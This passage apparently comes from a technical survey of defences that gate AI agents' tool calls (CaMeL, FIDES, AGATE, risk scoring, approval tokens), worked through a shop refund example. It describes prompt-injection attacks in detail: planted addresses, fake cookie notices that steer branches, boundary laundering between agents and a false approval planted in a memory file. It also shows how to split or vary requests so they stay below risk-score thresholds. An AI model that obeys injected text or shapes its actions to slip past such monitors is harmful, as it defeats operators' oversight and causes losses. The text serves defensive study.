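*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the remaining danger with a short plan. The program reads a channel's messages, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and writes to that address. An attacker who can post in the channel cannot add a step to the plan, but can post a false address for Bob. CaMeL therefore attaches a record of sources and permitted readers to every value. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function that checks these labels and returns allow or deny with a reason. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, it blocks the message because the address came from the channel.

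Nikolaou and colleagues also check some rules before the plan starts. Their software converts the program into a finite set of states and searches for a path that breaks a rule, such as one that isolates a computer before anyone has approved it. The planner receives any such path and can repair the plan before it fails halfway. However, the software simplifies loops, so it may block some safe plans, and rules about actual values can only be checked once the program runs.

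*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports that none of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL. That version completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than lighter defences, because it may have to write, run and rewrite a program for each task.

The labels also have to cover indirect influence, meaning the effect of data on which steps run. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attackers planted false data, and 23.1% of attacks got past CaMeL's normal policies. None did when the labels also covered indirect influence.

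Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this kind of influence branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a screen, where the plan must anticipate pop-ups and failed clicks. Plans averaged about 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches in AgentDojo. For example, an attacker can draw a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan includes a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and reaches the attacker's site without departing from the plan.

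Argument policies help little here because a click at given coordinates may close a notice or delete a file. The adapted system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. Three of the authors work at AI Sequrity Company, and two of the team helped create CaMeL.

### FIDES: hiding what would spoil the context

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, lets the planner proceed one step at a time. When a tool returns a field with a more restrictive label than the agent's context, the software stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For example, the agent might see when its emails arrived but not what they contain. It can pass the hidden value to a tool without reading it, query an isolated model about it, or read it directly. Reading it directly makes the context untrusted and restricts the agent's later tool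 calls.

An answer from the isolated model can have a fixed type, such as yes or no, which becomes part of the answer's label. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any email contains a meeting request. The planner gets a yes or no from the isolated model. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar. A policy can let a yes-or-no answer affect an important call, since one bit is too little to carry an instruction. A planted email could still cause a false yes. The benchmark runs did not use these typed answers.

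On AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with them, after removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The percentages of tasks completed without an attack were as follows:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, labels checked | FIDES, labels checked |
|---|---|---|---|
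| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes about 8 percentage points more of the tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. But a company that now runs an unchecked agent would see average completion across the four groups fall from 84% to 50%. Better models reduce this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

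Many of the failures were deliberate. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

The absence of successful attacks depends partly on how the researchers labelled the fields. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it. An operator has no list of the fields that attackers will target, and an attacker could exploit any field that the operator wrongly marks as trusted.

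Kolluri and colleagues extended FIDES with a planner called Prudentia, which has access to the labels and policies and can prompt a person to endorse a piece of data. If a harmless email lists ten jobs that each need approval, endorsing the email changes its label to T and replaces ten approval requests with one. With the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action. The evaluation assumes that people approve and refuse correctly. A mistaken endorsement can do more harm than a mistaken approval of a single job, because a person who carelessly endorsed the email would also approve an eleventh job that an attacker had added to it.

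### How labels get lost between agents

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, defeated a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. In their attack, a user asks the main agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, which contain a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The main agent's program has the records summarised, inserts the summary into the sentence "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", and passes the whole text to a notification agent.

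No privileged model has read the planted instruction up to this point. But the notification agent treats everything from the main agent as its user's request, so its privileged model reads the instruction and adds the email to its plan. Every grant in a delegation chain could be valid here, because the notification agent is allowed to send emails. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure "boundary laundering". They prove that it is possible in any hierarchy with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, if the agents can pass results on freely.

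Multi-CaMeL gives each call between agents one field for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels as it passes between agents. In a version of AgentDojo with several agents, an average of 12.9% of attacks across five models succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. These were the benchmark's own attacks, and stronger ones designed for a particular model might succeed more often.

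On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that putting CaMeL on each agent cut task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. Co-author Ilia Shumailov helped create CaMeL and works at AI Sequrity Company.

### AGATE: looking for copied text

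CaMeL and FIDES change how an agent plans. AGATE (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), developed at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, instead connects to existing agent software without changing its code. Its origin and chain modules record what the agent has read and search later calls for copies of it, rather than following information through the model. For each file, web page or tool result, AGATE stores the source and fingerprints of 12-character stretches of text. If a matching stretch appears in a call that crosses a protected boundary, such as a message to an outside address, AGATE applies the policy for that source and destination.

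A separate module checks authority. The operator can declare tools in advance, and a person can approve an individual call through the agent software. An approval covers one session and the exact arguments the person saw. By default, it expires after 30 minutes or three uses. Text the agent reads cannot create an approval.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with a refund task in which a planted memory file stated that the user had approved two refunds indefinitely. The operator had declared no tools in advance, so AGATE denied the refund call for lack of authority. If the operator had declared the refund tool without limits, the authority check would have passed, leaving only the search for copied text to catch the call.

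Across 12 business scenarios with simulated tools, AGATE issued 5 denials for lack of authority when the operator had declared 22 tools, and 11 when it had declared none. Denials over data fell from 23 to 8. Zhang and colleagues caution that these figures count denials, not attacks prevented. In one scenario, AGATE refused a call to delete mail permanently but allowed the next call after the agent rewrote the arguments. CaMeL's labels would persist through such rewriting, because every value derived from labelled data inherits the label.

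Copied text is also common in legitimate work. AGATE issued eight denials across 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five blocked legitimate reuse of text, two came from mistaken matches on file names, and one correctly applied the configured rule. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of these tasks failed as a result. They had earlier removed four false denials by ignoring the fields in which an agent describes or justifies a command.

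### Intent certificates: comparing the call with the task

A gate can also compare a call with what the user asked for, without tracing each value. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026), who both work at the company Accentrust, propose doing this with a short-lived certificate. Software derives the certificate from the user's authenticated message alone and ignores attachments, web pages and the agent's earlier output. If the user writes "show me this period's records and summarize any anomalies", the certificate permits reading and summarising records from that period. The gate hides the export tool from the agent and refuses an export if the agent requests one anyway.

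A certificate is valid only if its hash matches the user's message, it belongs to the same user, application and session, it refers to the current versions of the policy and the tool list, and nobody has revoked it or let it expire. The gate then tests each call for consistency. Let *I*<sup>+</sup> and *I*<sup>−</sup> be the kinds of action that the certificate allows and forbids. A call to tool *t* with arguments *x* and predicted effect *e* is consistent if

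Class(*t*) ⊆ *I*<sup>+</sup>, Class(*t*) ∩ *I*<sup>−</sup> = ∅, and both *x* and *e* lie within the certificate's bounds.

The call must also satisfy the ordinary access policy, so a mistaken certificate cannot grant new permissions, but it can fail to restrict existing ones. The software that writes the certificate may use a language model, which can misread the request.

In Zhu and Wang's synthetic tests, supplying correct certificates reduced their indicator of excess authority from 1 to 0. In 306 trials with language models in the loop, the gate with certificates completed no unsafe action, but it accepted unsafe drafts at rates between 9% and 27%, depending on the model. These drafts never ran, although a reviewer might have approved them later. A stricter procedure eliminated the unsafe drafts but also stopped much of the legitimate work.

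For request C, the result depends on what the customer writes. If the customer writes only "refund order A-1042", the certificate can restrict the destination to the card on file, and the account number fails the check without the system having to track the document. If the customer asks for the money to go to "the account in the attached letter", either the certificate must leave the destination open or the system must ask the customer a question.

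### A genuine instruction can still be a bad one

In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tasks, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions from the agent because they were labelled untrusted. The agent saw a large amount, which was labelled trusted, and changed the password without reading the description. The call complied with the policy, although the agent had only guessed that the transaction was suspicious.

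Kolluri and colleagues accept that their checks can replace human approval for stopping attacks, but not for catching a model's misunderstandings and fabrications. They also assume that the user, the planner and the tools can be trusted, so their design does not protect against an attacker who has altered a tool's description, or against a malicious user such as the thief who might be behind request D.

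## Risk scoring: turning a request into a number and a threshold

Request D passed origin verification, even though a thief could have entered the new account number. Risk scoring handles requests like this one, which come from an acceptable source but have features that often accompany fraud or mistakes. The gate assigns points to each of these features and adds them up.

In the refund example, the gate lets requests that score 39 or lower run, sends those that score 40 to 69 to a member of staff, and denies those that score 70 or higher.

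| Feature | Points | A: $180 to the card on file | B: $480 to the card on file | D: $480 to a new account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any refund | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Amount above $250 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Destination not used before | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Earlier refund on the same order within 24 hours | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 30 | 45 | 70 |
| Result | | Runs | Goes to a person | Denied |

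The gate involves a person if the amount is large or the destination is new, and denies the request if both are true. It takes the amount and destination from the canonical request, and looks up earlier refunds and destinations in the recorded state. The recorded state must also include the time the gate used for the 24-hour rule.

### One refund split into three

Suppose the agent requests three refunds of $160 on the same order instead of one of $480. Each amount is below $250, and the money goes to the card on file.

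| Request | Score without the history term | Score with the history term |
|---|---|---|
| Single refund of $480 | 45: goes to a person | 45: goes to a person |
| First refund of $160 | 30: runs | 30: runs |
| Second refund of $160 | 30: runs | 50: goes to a person |
| Third refund of $160 | 30: runs | 50: goes to a person |

With the history term, the shop pays $160 automatically and a staff member decides on the other two refunds. The shop would otherwise pay the full $480 without any staff member seeing the requests. Idempotency keys don't prevent this, because these are three separate refunds, not retries of one. If the agent had an innocent reason for splitting the payment, such as a customer returning three items on the same day, the staff member can approve the other two.

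Anyone who knows a scoring formula can shape requests to stay below its thresholds. The shop's history term covers only one order and one day, so three refunds on three orders would each score 30, as would three refunds on the same order made 25 hours apart. The shop could extend the period or count all of a customer's refunds together, but it would then send more honest customers' requests to staff.

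### The Agent Control Protocol

Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, published a more general formula with the same thresholds for an agent of standard autonomy. Fernandez, who is affiliated with TraslaIA, designed both the protocol and the tests of it. The risk score is

*RS* = min(100, *B* + *F*<sub>res</sub> + *F*<sub>ctx</sub> + *F*<sub>hist</sub> + *F*<sub>anom</sub>).

| Term | What it covers | Published points |
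|---|---|---|
| *B* (base) | Type of action | Reading 0, payment 35 |
| *F*<sub>res</sub> (resource) | Sensitivity of the resource | Public 0, sensitive 15, restricted 45 |
| *F*<sub>ctx</sub> (context) | Circumstances of the request | Network address outside the company 20, outside working hours 15 |
| *F*<sub>hist</sub> (history) | The agent's last 24 hours | Recent denial 20, unusual frequency 15 |
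| *F*<sub>anom</sub> (anomaly) | Patterns in recent requests | More than 10 requests in a minute 20, at least three denials in 24 hours 15, at least three repetitions in five minutes 15 |

A payment from a sensitive account scores 35 + 15 = 50 and goes to a person. If the request comes from outside the company's network, the score rises to 70 and the gate denies it. Three denials within ten minutes also trigger a lockout, during which the gate refuses all the agent's requests, whatever their score.

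In Fernandez's main test, one agent made 500 identical transfer requests, each scoring 35 points on its own. A scorer without history approved all 500, but the gate, which used history, approved only the first two. The third through tenth requests each received 15 extra points for repetition, which brought their score to 50 and sent them to a person. From the eleventh request, another 20 points for frequency raised the score to 70, and the gate denied the request. After three denials, the lockout stopped the remaining 487.

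This is good evidence that the counters work as designed, but we can infer little from it about how well they would separate harmful activity from ordinary activity. The requests were synthetic, and Fernandez gave them all the same timestamp so that none would drop out of the counting periods. A payroll agent making 500 legitimate transfers from one account would be stopped in the same way.

### When history counts against the wrong request

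Fernandez also found a flaw in an earlier version of the formula. An agent read public data 11 times within a minute, and each read scored 0. It then requested a transfer from a sensitive account, which would normally score 50 and go to a person. Because the gate counted all the agent's requests together, the harmless reads added 20 points to the transfer's score, and the gate denied the request.

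The repaired version keeps a separate count for each combination of agent, action and resource. The transfer then scored 50 again, while 11 repeated transfers from the same account still raised the score to 85 and led to a denial.

However, separate counts make it easier for agents to stay below a limit. The repetition rule had always kept separate counts. Fernandez tested it with ten requests that each named a slightly different resource, and all ten stayed at 55, whereas identical requests reached 70 on the fourth attempt. The gate also counts each agent separately, so five agents drawing on the same account can make ten transfers between them before a person has to approve any. A shop concerned about its total losses would also need a count for each account across all agents.

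Another test used a real language model, the small, open DeepSeek-R1 8B. Weather reports contained a planted instruction to transfer 9,999 to an attacker, and the model attempted the transfer twice. Each attempt scored 80, and the gate denied both. The agent then requested a legitimate transfer of $50 to a savings account, which the gate also denied with a score of 80. The formula has no term for the amount or the recipient, and the demonstration classed every transfer as restricted, so each received 35 + 45 points.

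Fernandez notes that a production system would class the savings account as sensitive, which would raise the score to 50 and send the transfer to a person. That solution depends on somebody labelling each account correctly. The $50 transfer was also the third denial, so it locked the agent out for five minutes. An attacker who provokes three denials can therefore stop all of the agent's work for that time. In a separate simulation, an attack still affected scores an hour later. A system audit that had previously scored 60 and gone to a person now scored 75, and the gate denied it. Fernandez regards this as deliberate tightening after an incident.

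Fernandez reports no false denials in 20 test requests under five threshold settings, but counts a denial as false only if the default thresholds approve the request. The count therefore excludes any legitimate request that the defaults deny, such as the $50 transfer.

### Who keeps the count

Fernandez compared the protocol with Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine, on ten identical transfers, with the counters set to lower limits than usual. The protocol approved two transfers, sent one to a person, denied three and refused four under the lockout. Open Policy Agent allowed all ten when its policy used only the current request. When given a running count, it also denied requests once the count reached the limit.

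The comparison therefore supports using history more than it supports this particular protocol. Fernandez's remaining argument is that two refund requests arriving together can both run, because the gate may look up the order for both before it records either. Each lookup finds no earlier refund, so both requests score 30 and run. To prevent this, the gate must read the history, decide and update the history in one indivisible step.

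With Open Policy Agent, the surrounding software has to provide that guarantee. The Agent Control Protocol provides it only if its database keeps simultaneous evaluations separate, which Fernandez states as an assumption. With either system, a shop could get the same protection by locking the order's record until the gate finishes processing the first request.

### Policies over whole paths

Counting works for repeated refunds but misses harmful combinations of permitted steps, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing its contents to an outsider. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose evaluating each step against the whole path that led to it. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with the company Kyvvu. They define a policy *j* as a function

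π<sub>*j*</sub>(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1],

where *A* is the agent, *P* the steps it has completed, *s*\* the step it proposes, and Σ a set of records shared by all the organisation's agents. The output is the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that ignores *P* and Σ and returns only 0 or 1.

The policy against leaks gives every data source a sensitivity level. When an agent tries to send something outside the organisation, the risk score is the highest level the agent has read divided by the top of the scale. An outgoing email scores 0.6 if the most sensitive file the agent has read is level 3 on a scale of 0 to 5, and 0 if the agent has read only level 0 data.

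Another policy enforces an information barrier between a bank's advisory and trading sides. It returns 1 if an agent has accessed restricted data on one side and its next step involves the other. The policy requires the shared records because an agent can get restricted information from another agent without opening the original file.

Kaptein and colleagues combine the results of several policies into one violation score:

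*v* = 1 − (1 − π<sub>1</sub>)(1 − π<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − π<sub>*n*</sub>).

If two policies return 0.6 and 0.2, then *v* = 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68. This is the chance of at least one violation if the two are independent. If the same confidential file triggers both policies, the calculation counts the same risk twice.

The organisation then sets a risk budget, which limits the expected number of violations across all its agents. Blocking every task would satisfy any budget, so Kaptein and colleagues set the goal of completing as much useful work as possible within it. For most of their policies, a gate can keep a short summary of the path instead of rereading it in full at each step. The summary holds details such as the highest sensitivity level so far, the number of steps and whether a person has given approval.

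Kaptein and colleagues present the framework without experiments and name risk calibration as an open problem. In the leak policy, for example, somebody chose the labels 3 and 5, so their ratio of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of such emails leak anything.

### When every local check passes

Pieces of information that are harmless separately can also combine into a leak. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two agents contribute the numbers 12 and 34, and a third joins them into the access code 1234. A check that searches each message for the complete code finds nothing, and the third agent can then propose sending the code to somebody who should not have it.

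In a test of 480 forbidden actions, the gate let 413 through when it examined the messages one at a time and none when it examined them together. Examining them together did not reduce useful work, since 459 of 480 permitted actions succeeded under both methods.

The experiment used protected items that had been split up for the purpose, so it does not show how often such leaks occur in practice. When language models wrote the messages, the pieces formed a forbidden item in only 3 of 60 cases, and the joint check blocked all three. The joint check also has to work out what the pieces form. In another test, which spread each record across up to 15 agents, it failed to do so in 19 of 168 cases, even though every piece was available. The test gate allowed actions it could not resolve. Failing closed would have blocked them, along with any permitted actions it could not resolve.

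### Measured risk in access control

The idea of measuring the risk of each access comes partly from the handling of government secrets. In December 2004, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, criticised the existing rules for classified documents as too rigid. It wanted risk "increased to its tolerable maximum (but no higher)" rather than minimised (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2004).

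JASON proposed assessing each transaction instead of classifying a document by the damage its disclosure could cause, as the old system did. The Washington Times (2004) reported that the group considered it less risky to show a cleared person a document once on a secure screen than to hand over a paper copy. JASON also suggested trading risk in tokens, with one token equal to the risk of giving an average person with Secret clearance one day's on-screen access to one document.

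Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, objected that JASON offered no mathematical way to calculate a token's value. The team, from IBM and the US Department of Defense, started from multi-level security, in which a computer compares a person's clearance with a document's classification. They replaced its yes-or-no answer with a quantity:

quantified risk = probability of damage × value of damage.

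An access with a 2% chance of causing $5,000 of damage has a risk of $100. One with a 0.1% chance of causing $200,000 has a risk of $200, so it is riskier despite being much less likely to go wrong.

The system allows an access below a "soft boundary" and denies it above a "hard boundary". In between, it allows the access with precautions, such as closer auditing or running the software in isolation. It can also deduct the risk above the soft boundary from the user's risk budget. With a soft boundary of $100, an access with a risk of $140 would use $40 of the budget. The organisation would reward users who achieved good results for the amount of risk they took. A budget could limit an agent in the same way, but the rewards were designed for human employees.

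Cheng and colleagues describe the probabilities as guesses. They argue that people can often tell which of two accesses is more likely to be misused, even if they cannot measure how likely. The system therefore ranks accesses with an index and assigns probabilities that rise with it. The organisation adjusts these probabilities with experience. Whoever writes the policy chooses the unit of value.

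Risk-adaptive access control weighs the user's operational need against the security risk, and the situation determines how much each counts. In an emergency, a strong need could justify access that the system would normally refuse. McGraw presented this approach for the US National Security Agency in *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* (2009). NIST's definition, *Risk Adaptive (Adaptable) Access Control*, lists the strength of the login method, the security of the connection and the user's location as possible measures of risk.

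These systems used risk estimates partly to relax rigid rules, so a mistaken estimate could release information that the old rules would have protected. The abstract of *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* also warns that a malicious user may cause damage before precautions take effect and that calculating risk may be slow.

The warning about damage applies to refunds because extra auditing does not recover money already paid out. The refund gate therefore has a person review requests in the middle band before payment. Speed is less of a problem when the score is a simple sum. Fernandez measured less than a microsecond per decision, although reading the history from a separate database takes much longer.

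### Calibration and base rates

A score is calibrated when its users know how often requests with that score turn out to be harmful. Suppose, as an invented example, that the shop investigates 10,000 past requests with the three most common scores:

| Score | Requests | Improper refunds | Share improper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% |
| 45 | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| 50 | 300 | 12 | 4% |

Staff reviewed the 1,000 requests that scored 45 or 50. Only 19 of them, about one in 53, were improper. The score is still useful, because an escalated request was 19 times as likely to be improper as one that scored 30. Most escalations were unnecessary because improper refunds are rare, making up only 28 of the 10,000 requests, a base rate of 0.28%.

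If improper refunds became ten times as common in every row and the number of proper ones stayed the same, staff would find 190 among 1,171 escalated requests, or about one in six. A score of 45 would then indicate a much higher chance that a refund was improper, although the formula had not changed. When improper refunds are rare, a reviewer who approves 50 requests in a row may also stop reading them carefully. Kaptein and colleagues warn that approval under time pressure can become a rubber stamp.

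With calibrated scores, the shop can base its thresholds on costs. Suppose a review costs $4 of staff time and always catches an improper refund, on which the shop would otherwise lose the whole amount. If a score of 45 means a 1% chance that the refund is improper, the expected loss on a $480 refund with that score is $4.80, so a review is worthwhile. On a $300 refund with the same score, the expected loss is $3, less than the cost of the review. On a $180 refund with a score of 30, it is 0.1% of the amount, or 18 cents. The point system escalates both the $480 and $300 refunds because it gives 15 points to every amount above $250.

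Real data would be harder to interpret. With only nine improper refunds among 9,000, the true rate could easily be half or twice 0.1%. The shop also doesn't learn whether denied requests were improper unless it investigates some of them. Results from one month may not apply to the next if attackers change their methods or the shop switches to another model. Card issuers can check their fraud scores against many disputed payments, but a shop with a new agent starts with almost no outcomes to compare with its scores.

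### Adding points that have no unit

Even carefully chosen points may only rank the risk factors. The shop may be confident that a new destination is more worrying than a repeated refund, and a repeated refund more worrying than a large amount. This ranking doesn't establish how much more worrying each one is, but the total score depends on those differences.

For example, the shop could give a large amount 10 points instead of 15 and a new destination 35 instead of 25. The ranking of the three features stays the same, and so do the decisions on A, B and D. But other requests change places:

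| Request | Score with the original points | Score with the alternative points |
|---|---|---|
| Large repeated refund to the card on file | 65 | 60 |
| Small first refund to a new destination | 55 | 65 |

If the shop lowered the denial threshold to 65, the gate would deny only the repeated refund under the original points, and only the refund to a new destination under the alternative points. The ranking gives no reason to prefer either result.

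The investigated refunds show the same problem. The share of improper refunds rises tenfold between scores of 30 and 45, then fourfold over the next five points. A statistician could fit the points to past outcomes so that each point multiplied the odds by the same amount, or a trained model could output a probability directly, but both methods need outcome data that a new system lacks.

A gate can tolerate rough points if a score can only make its decision stricter. With the decisions ordered allow < escalate < deny, the gate applies

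final decision = the stricter of (decision under the hard rules, decision under the score).

No score can reverse a denial by the hard rules. Request C would fail even with a score of 0, because the shop does not accept destinations from documents. A score that is too low therefore cannot make the gate permit anything it would have refused without scoring, while a score that is too high leads to an unnecessary review or refusal. These errors can still be harmful, and the protection disappears if the shop relaxes its hard rules because it trusts the score.

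AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design that partly applies this principle. AWS sells the platform the design runs on, and the article reports no test results. The design scores each tool call on six signals, such as known injection phrases or credentials in the arguments, and can block the call before it runs. It also gives each agent a trust score based on its last 50 actions. Safety makes up 20% of the trust score, and accuracy, consistency, compliance and efficiency make up the rest.

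With these weights, an agent that scored 0 for safety and 100 for everything else would have a total of 80, within the range for "trusted" agents. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for safety that high scores elsewhere cannot offset. The gate also blocks a call if any rule forbids it, no matter how many other rules permit it.

However, the trust score also determines which rules apply. When a high score earns an agent a promotion, the system removes the rule that stopped it from writing or deleting data. A shop using this scheme would have to keep its ban on destinations that come from documents separate from the promotion system. Otherwise, a promotion could remove that ban, which is the rule that stopped request C.

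## Authorisation: the decision, and tying it to what is executed

Authorisation applies the policy and the recorded state to the canonical request, its verified origin and its risk score, and reaches a single decision. The gate must then make sure the action that runs is the one it allowed. Request A runs milliseconds after the decision, but request B may wait an hour for a member of staff, and the order can change in the meantime.

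### From default denial to a decision

A typical decision function denies a request by default and changes that outcome only if the request passes every test. It applies hard prohibitions first, then looks for a rule that permits this kind of action, and then compares the request with fixed limits. If the request is within those limits, the function checks whether the policy or the risk score requires human approval. Prohibitions come before escalation so that nobody can approve a forbidden request by mistake.

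Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, published a complete procedure of this type, the Open Agent Passport. Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which runs the reference version. The passport is a signed record of an agent's capabilities (the kinds of action it may take), its limits and its assurance level. That level reflects how thoroughly somebody has checked the identity behind the agent, from a self-declared name up to government-issued documents and bank statements. A separate policy pack holds the rules for each capability. Algorithm 1 takes a tool call, a passport and the policy packs, and works through these questions:

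| Lines | Question | Result if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Is the passport active? | Deny, with the passport's status as the reason |
| 3–4 | Does the passport list the capability that the call needs? | Deny: `oap.unknown_capability` |
| 5–7 | Does a policy pack exist for that capability? | Deny: `oap.fail_closed` |
| 8–9 | Does the assurance level reach the pack's minimum? | Deny: `oap.assurance_insufficient` |
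| 10–12 | Does the call avoid everything the pack's rules forbid? | Deny, with the code of the rule it broke |
| 13–14 | Can the agent act without approval? | Escalate: `oap.approval_required` |

A call that passes all six reaches line 15, which allows it. Every outcome produces a signed log entry.

The sample pack for refunds has three rules. They deny a refund if the amount exceeds the passport's limit, if the shop does not support the currency, or if the stated reason is not on a list. With a limit of $500, requests A and B pass, but so does C, because no rule checks the destination. The algorithm denies by default when a capability is unknown or a pack is missing, but once a pack exists, it allows any request that the rules do not deny. To block C, the shop would have to add a rule that denies refunds whose destination comes from outside its approved sources.

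Line 13 is also coarse, because it reads a setting in the passport. It escalates either all of an agent's otherwise acceptable refunds or none of them, so it cannot separate B from A. The March 2026 reference version did not yet implement the escalation branch, so companies that wanted human approval had to build it into their own applications.

Uchibeke claims five properties for the algorithm. It is deterministic, decides on every valid input, and fails closed if the passport is invalid or the pack is missing. These follow from the design, because the rules contain only comparisons and lookups in finite lists, and evaluation always finishes. Each decision also leaves a signed record, provided nobody has stolen the signing key.

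The remaining property, that no call runs without an allow decision, holds only if the software around the agent calls the gate before every tool call. Uchibeke lists this as an assumption, along with sound keys and a correctly built evaluation engine. The sample passport also sets a daily cap of $25,000, but the algorithm receives no record of earlier spending. Uchibeke acknowledges that several small transfers could together exceed a limit, and plans to add running totals in the next version.

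### When rules conflict

Suppose the shop's support team writes a rule that allows refunds of up to $500 to the card on file, and its finance team writes another that requires approval above $250. Request B matches both. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, resolve such conflicts by effect:

deny > approve > allow > default denial.

"Approve" here means that a person must approve, so B goes to a member of staff. If the fraud team had also forbidden refunds on that order, the gate would deny B without asking anyone. Default denial comes last because it applies only when no rule matches. The teams can write their rules separately because the order in which the gate reads them doesn't matter.

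The paper, whose authors work at the company SuperAgentX, is inconsistent here, because its policy language compares effects first but its formal model compares numeric priorities first. Under the formal model, an allow rule with priority 100 would override the fraud team's ban if the ban had priority 10. A gate that treats prohibitions as absolute has to compare effects first or reserve the highest priority for deny rules.

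Precedence also fails if a rule never reaches the evaluator. If the software that loads the policies omits the fraud team's file, the evaluator correctly finds that the remaining rules permit the refund. In *Beyond Policy Engines*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore separate a policy decision from admission, the judgment that the decision is a sufficient basis for acting. They work at Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, which is developing the architecture.

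Under their scheme, the gate keeps its own list of the policy sources required for each kind of decision. It checks that each source supplied a policy from the right issuer, with the right version and hash, and that the evaluator assessed this exact request. For the refund, the list includes the support team and the fraud team, so an allow based only on the support team's file is insufficient. If the fraud team's file is unavailable, the gate records the decision as unresolved rather than as a violation, but the refund still does not run. The scheme cannot detect when someone has left a required source off the list.

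Wang and colleagues tested these checks on 72 scenarios with two policy engines, Open Policy Agent and Cedar. Of the 144 resulting records, 111 reached the policy engine and met the researchers' expectations, but the gate admitted the request in only six of them. The test is therefore much stronger evidence that the gate refuses bad requests than that it admits good ones. A later review found that the gate could still admit a payment request with a required field missing. The separate reference program that the researchers used to check the gate had the same fault, so both gave the same wrong answer.

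### Tokens that work once

An execution token prevents an agent from getting approval for a $180 refund and then sending the payment software a refund of $1,800. The gate creates the token by signing the request's hash together with an expiry time and a one-time nonce. Before paying, the payment software verifies the signature and checks that the hash matches the request it received, the token hasn't expired and the nonce hasn't been used.

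*Agenra* (2026) applies the same idea to human approval. A reviewer's permit names the operation and its exact arguments, and the first attempt uses it up even if the tool fails. This avoids guessing whether a failed call had any effect, but the reviewer must approve any retry.

A single-use token does not stop a payment from being made twice. The payment software might crash after sending the money but before recording the result, and then send it again. *PACE* (2026) deals with this by recording that a call is about to be sent before sending it. After a crash, the software retries only if it can prove that the call was never sent.

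*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes another gap, which fresh tokens create. Suppose a member of staff approves B, the shop pays, and the reply gets lost. The agent asks again and receives a new token for the same approval. The new token is unused, so it passes a check for reused tokens and the shop pays $480 twice. The gate therefore has to record the approval itself, with a budget of one payment, and count every token issued under it against that budget.

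### Refund B: the order changes while a person decides

A token can guarantee that the arguments stay the same, but the facts that made them acceptable may change. Suppose B concerns an order for which the customer paid $600. While a staff member considers B, a colleague refunds $200 by phone for a damaged item.

| | Agent submits B at 14:05 | Staff member approves B at 14:40 |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | $480 to the card on file | $480 to the card on file |
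| Order record | Version 7, nothing refunded | Version 8, $200 refunded |
| Total refunded if B runs | $480 | $680 |
| Hash of the arguments | Original | Unchanged |
| Hash of the order record | Original | Different |

If the gate checks only the arguments, the shop refunds $80 more than the customer paid. Scoring B again does not prevent this, because the earlier refund raises the score from 45 to 65, which is still in the range that a person may approve, and the gate already has an approval.

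Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, offer two safeguards. Zhu and Wang are the Accentrust researchers behind the intent certificates described earlier. Their gateway turns most requests to change data into drafts, which have no effect until somebody approves them. Before creating a draft, it can run a preflight, which calculates what the action would do and returns

*h* = *H*(*C*(*t*, *x*, *I*(*t*, *x*))),

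where *t* is the tool, *x* the arguments, *I* the summary of the impact, *C* the canonical encoding from RFC 8785 and *H* a hash function. This preflight hash ties the approval to the summary as well as to the arguments. In B's case it would reveal the problem only if the summary included the total refunded and the gateway recalculated it after the approval. The protocol also lets the gateway reuse a stored preflight result, which would contain the old total.

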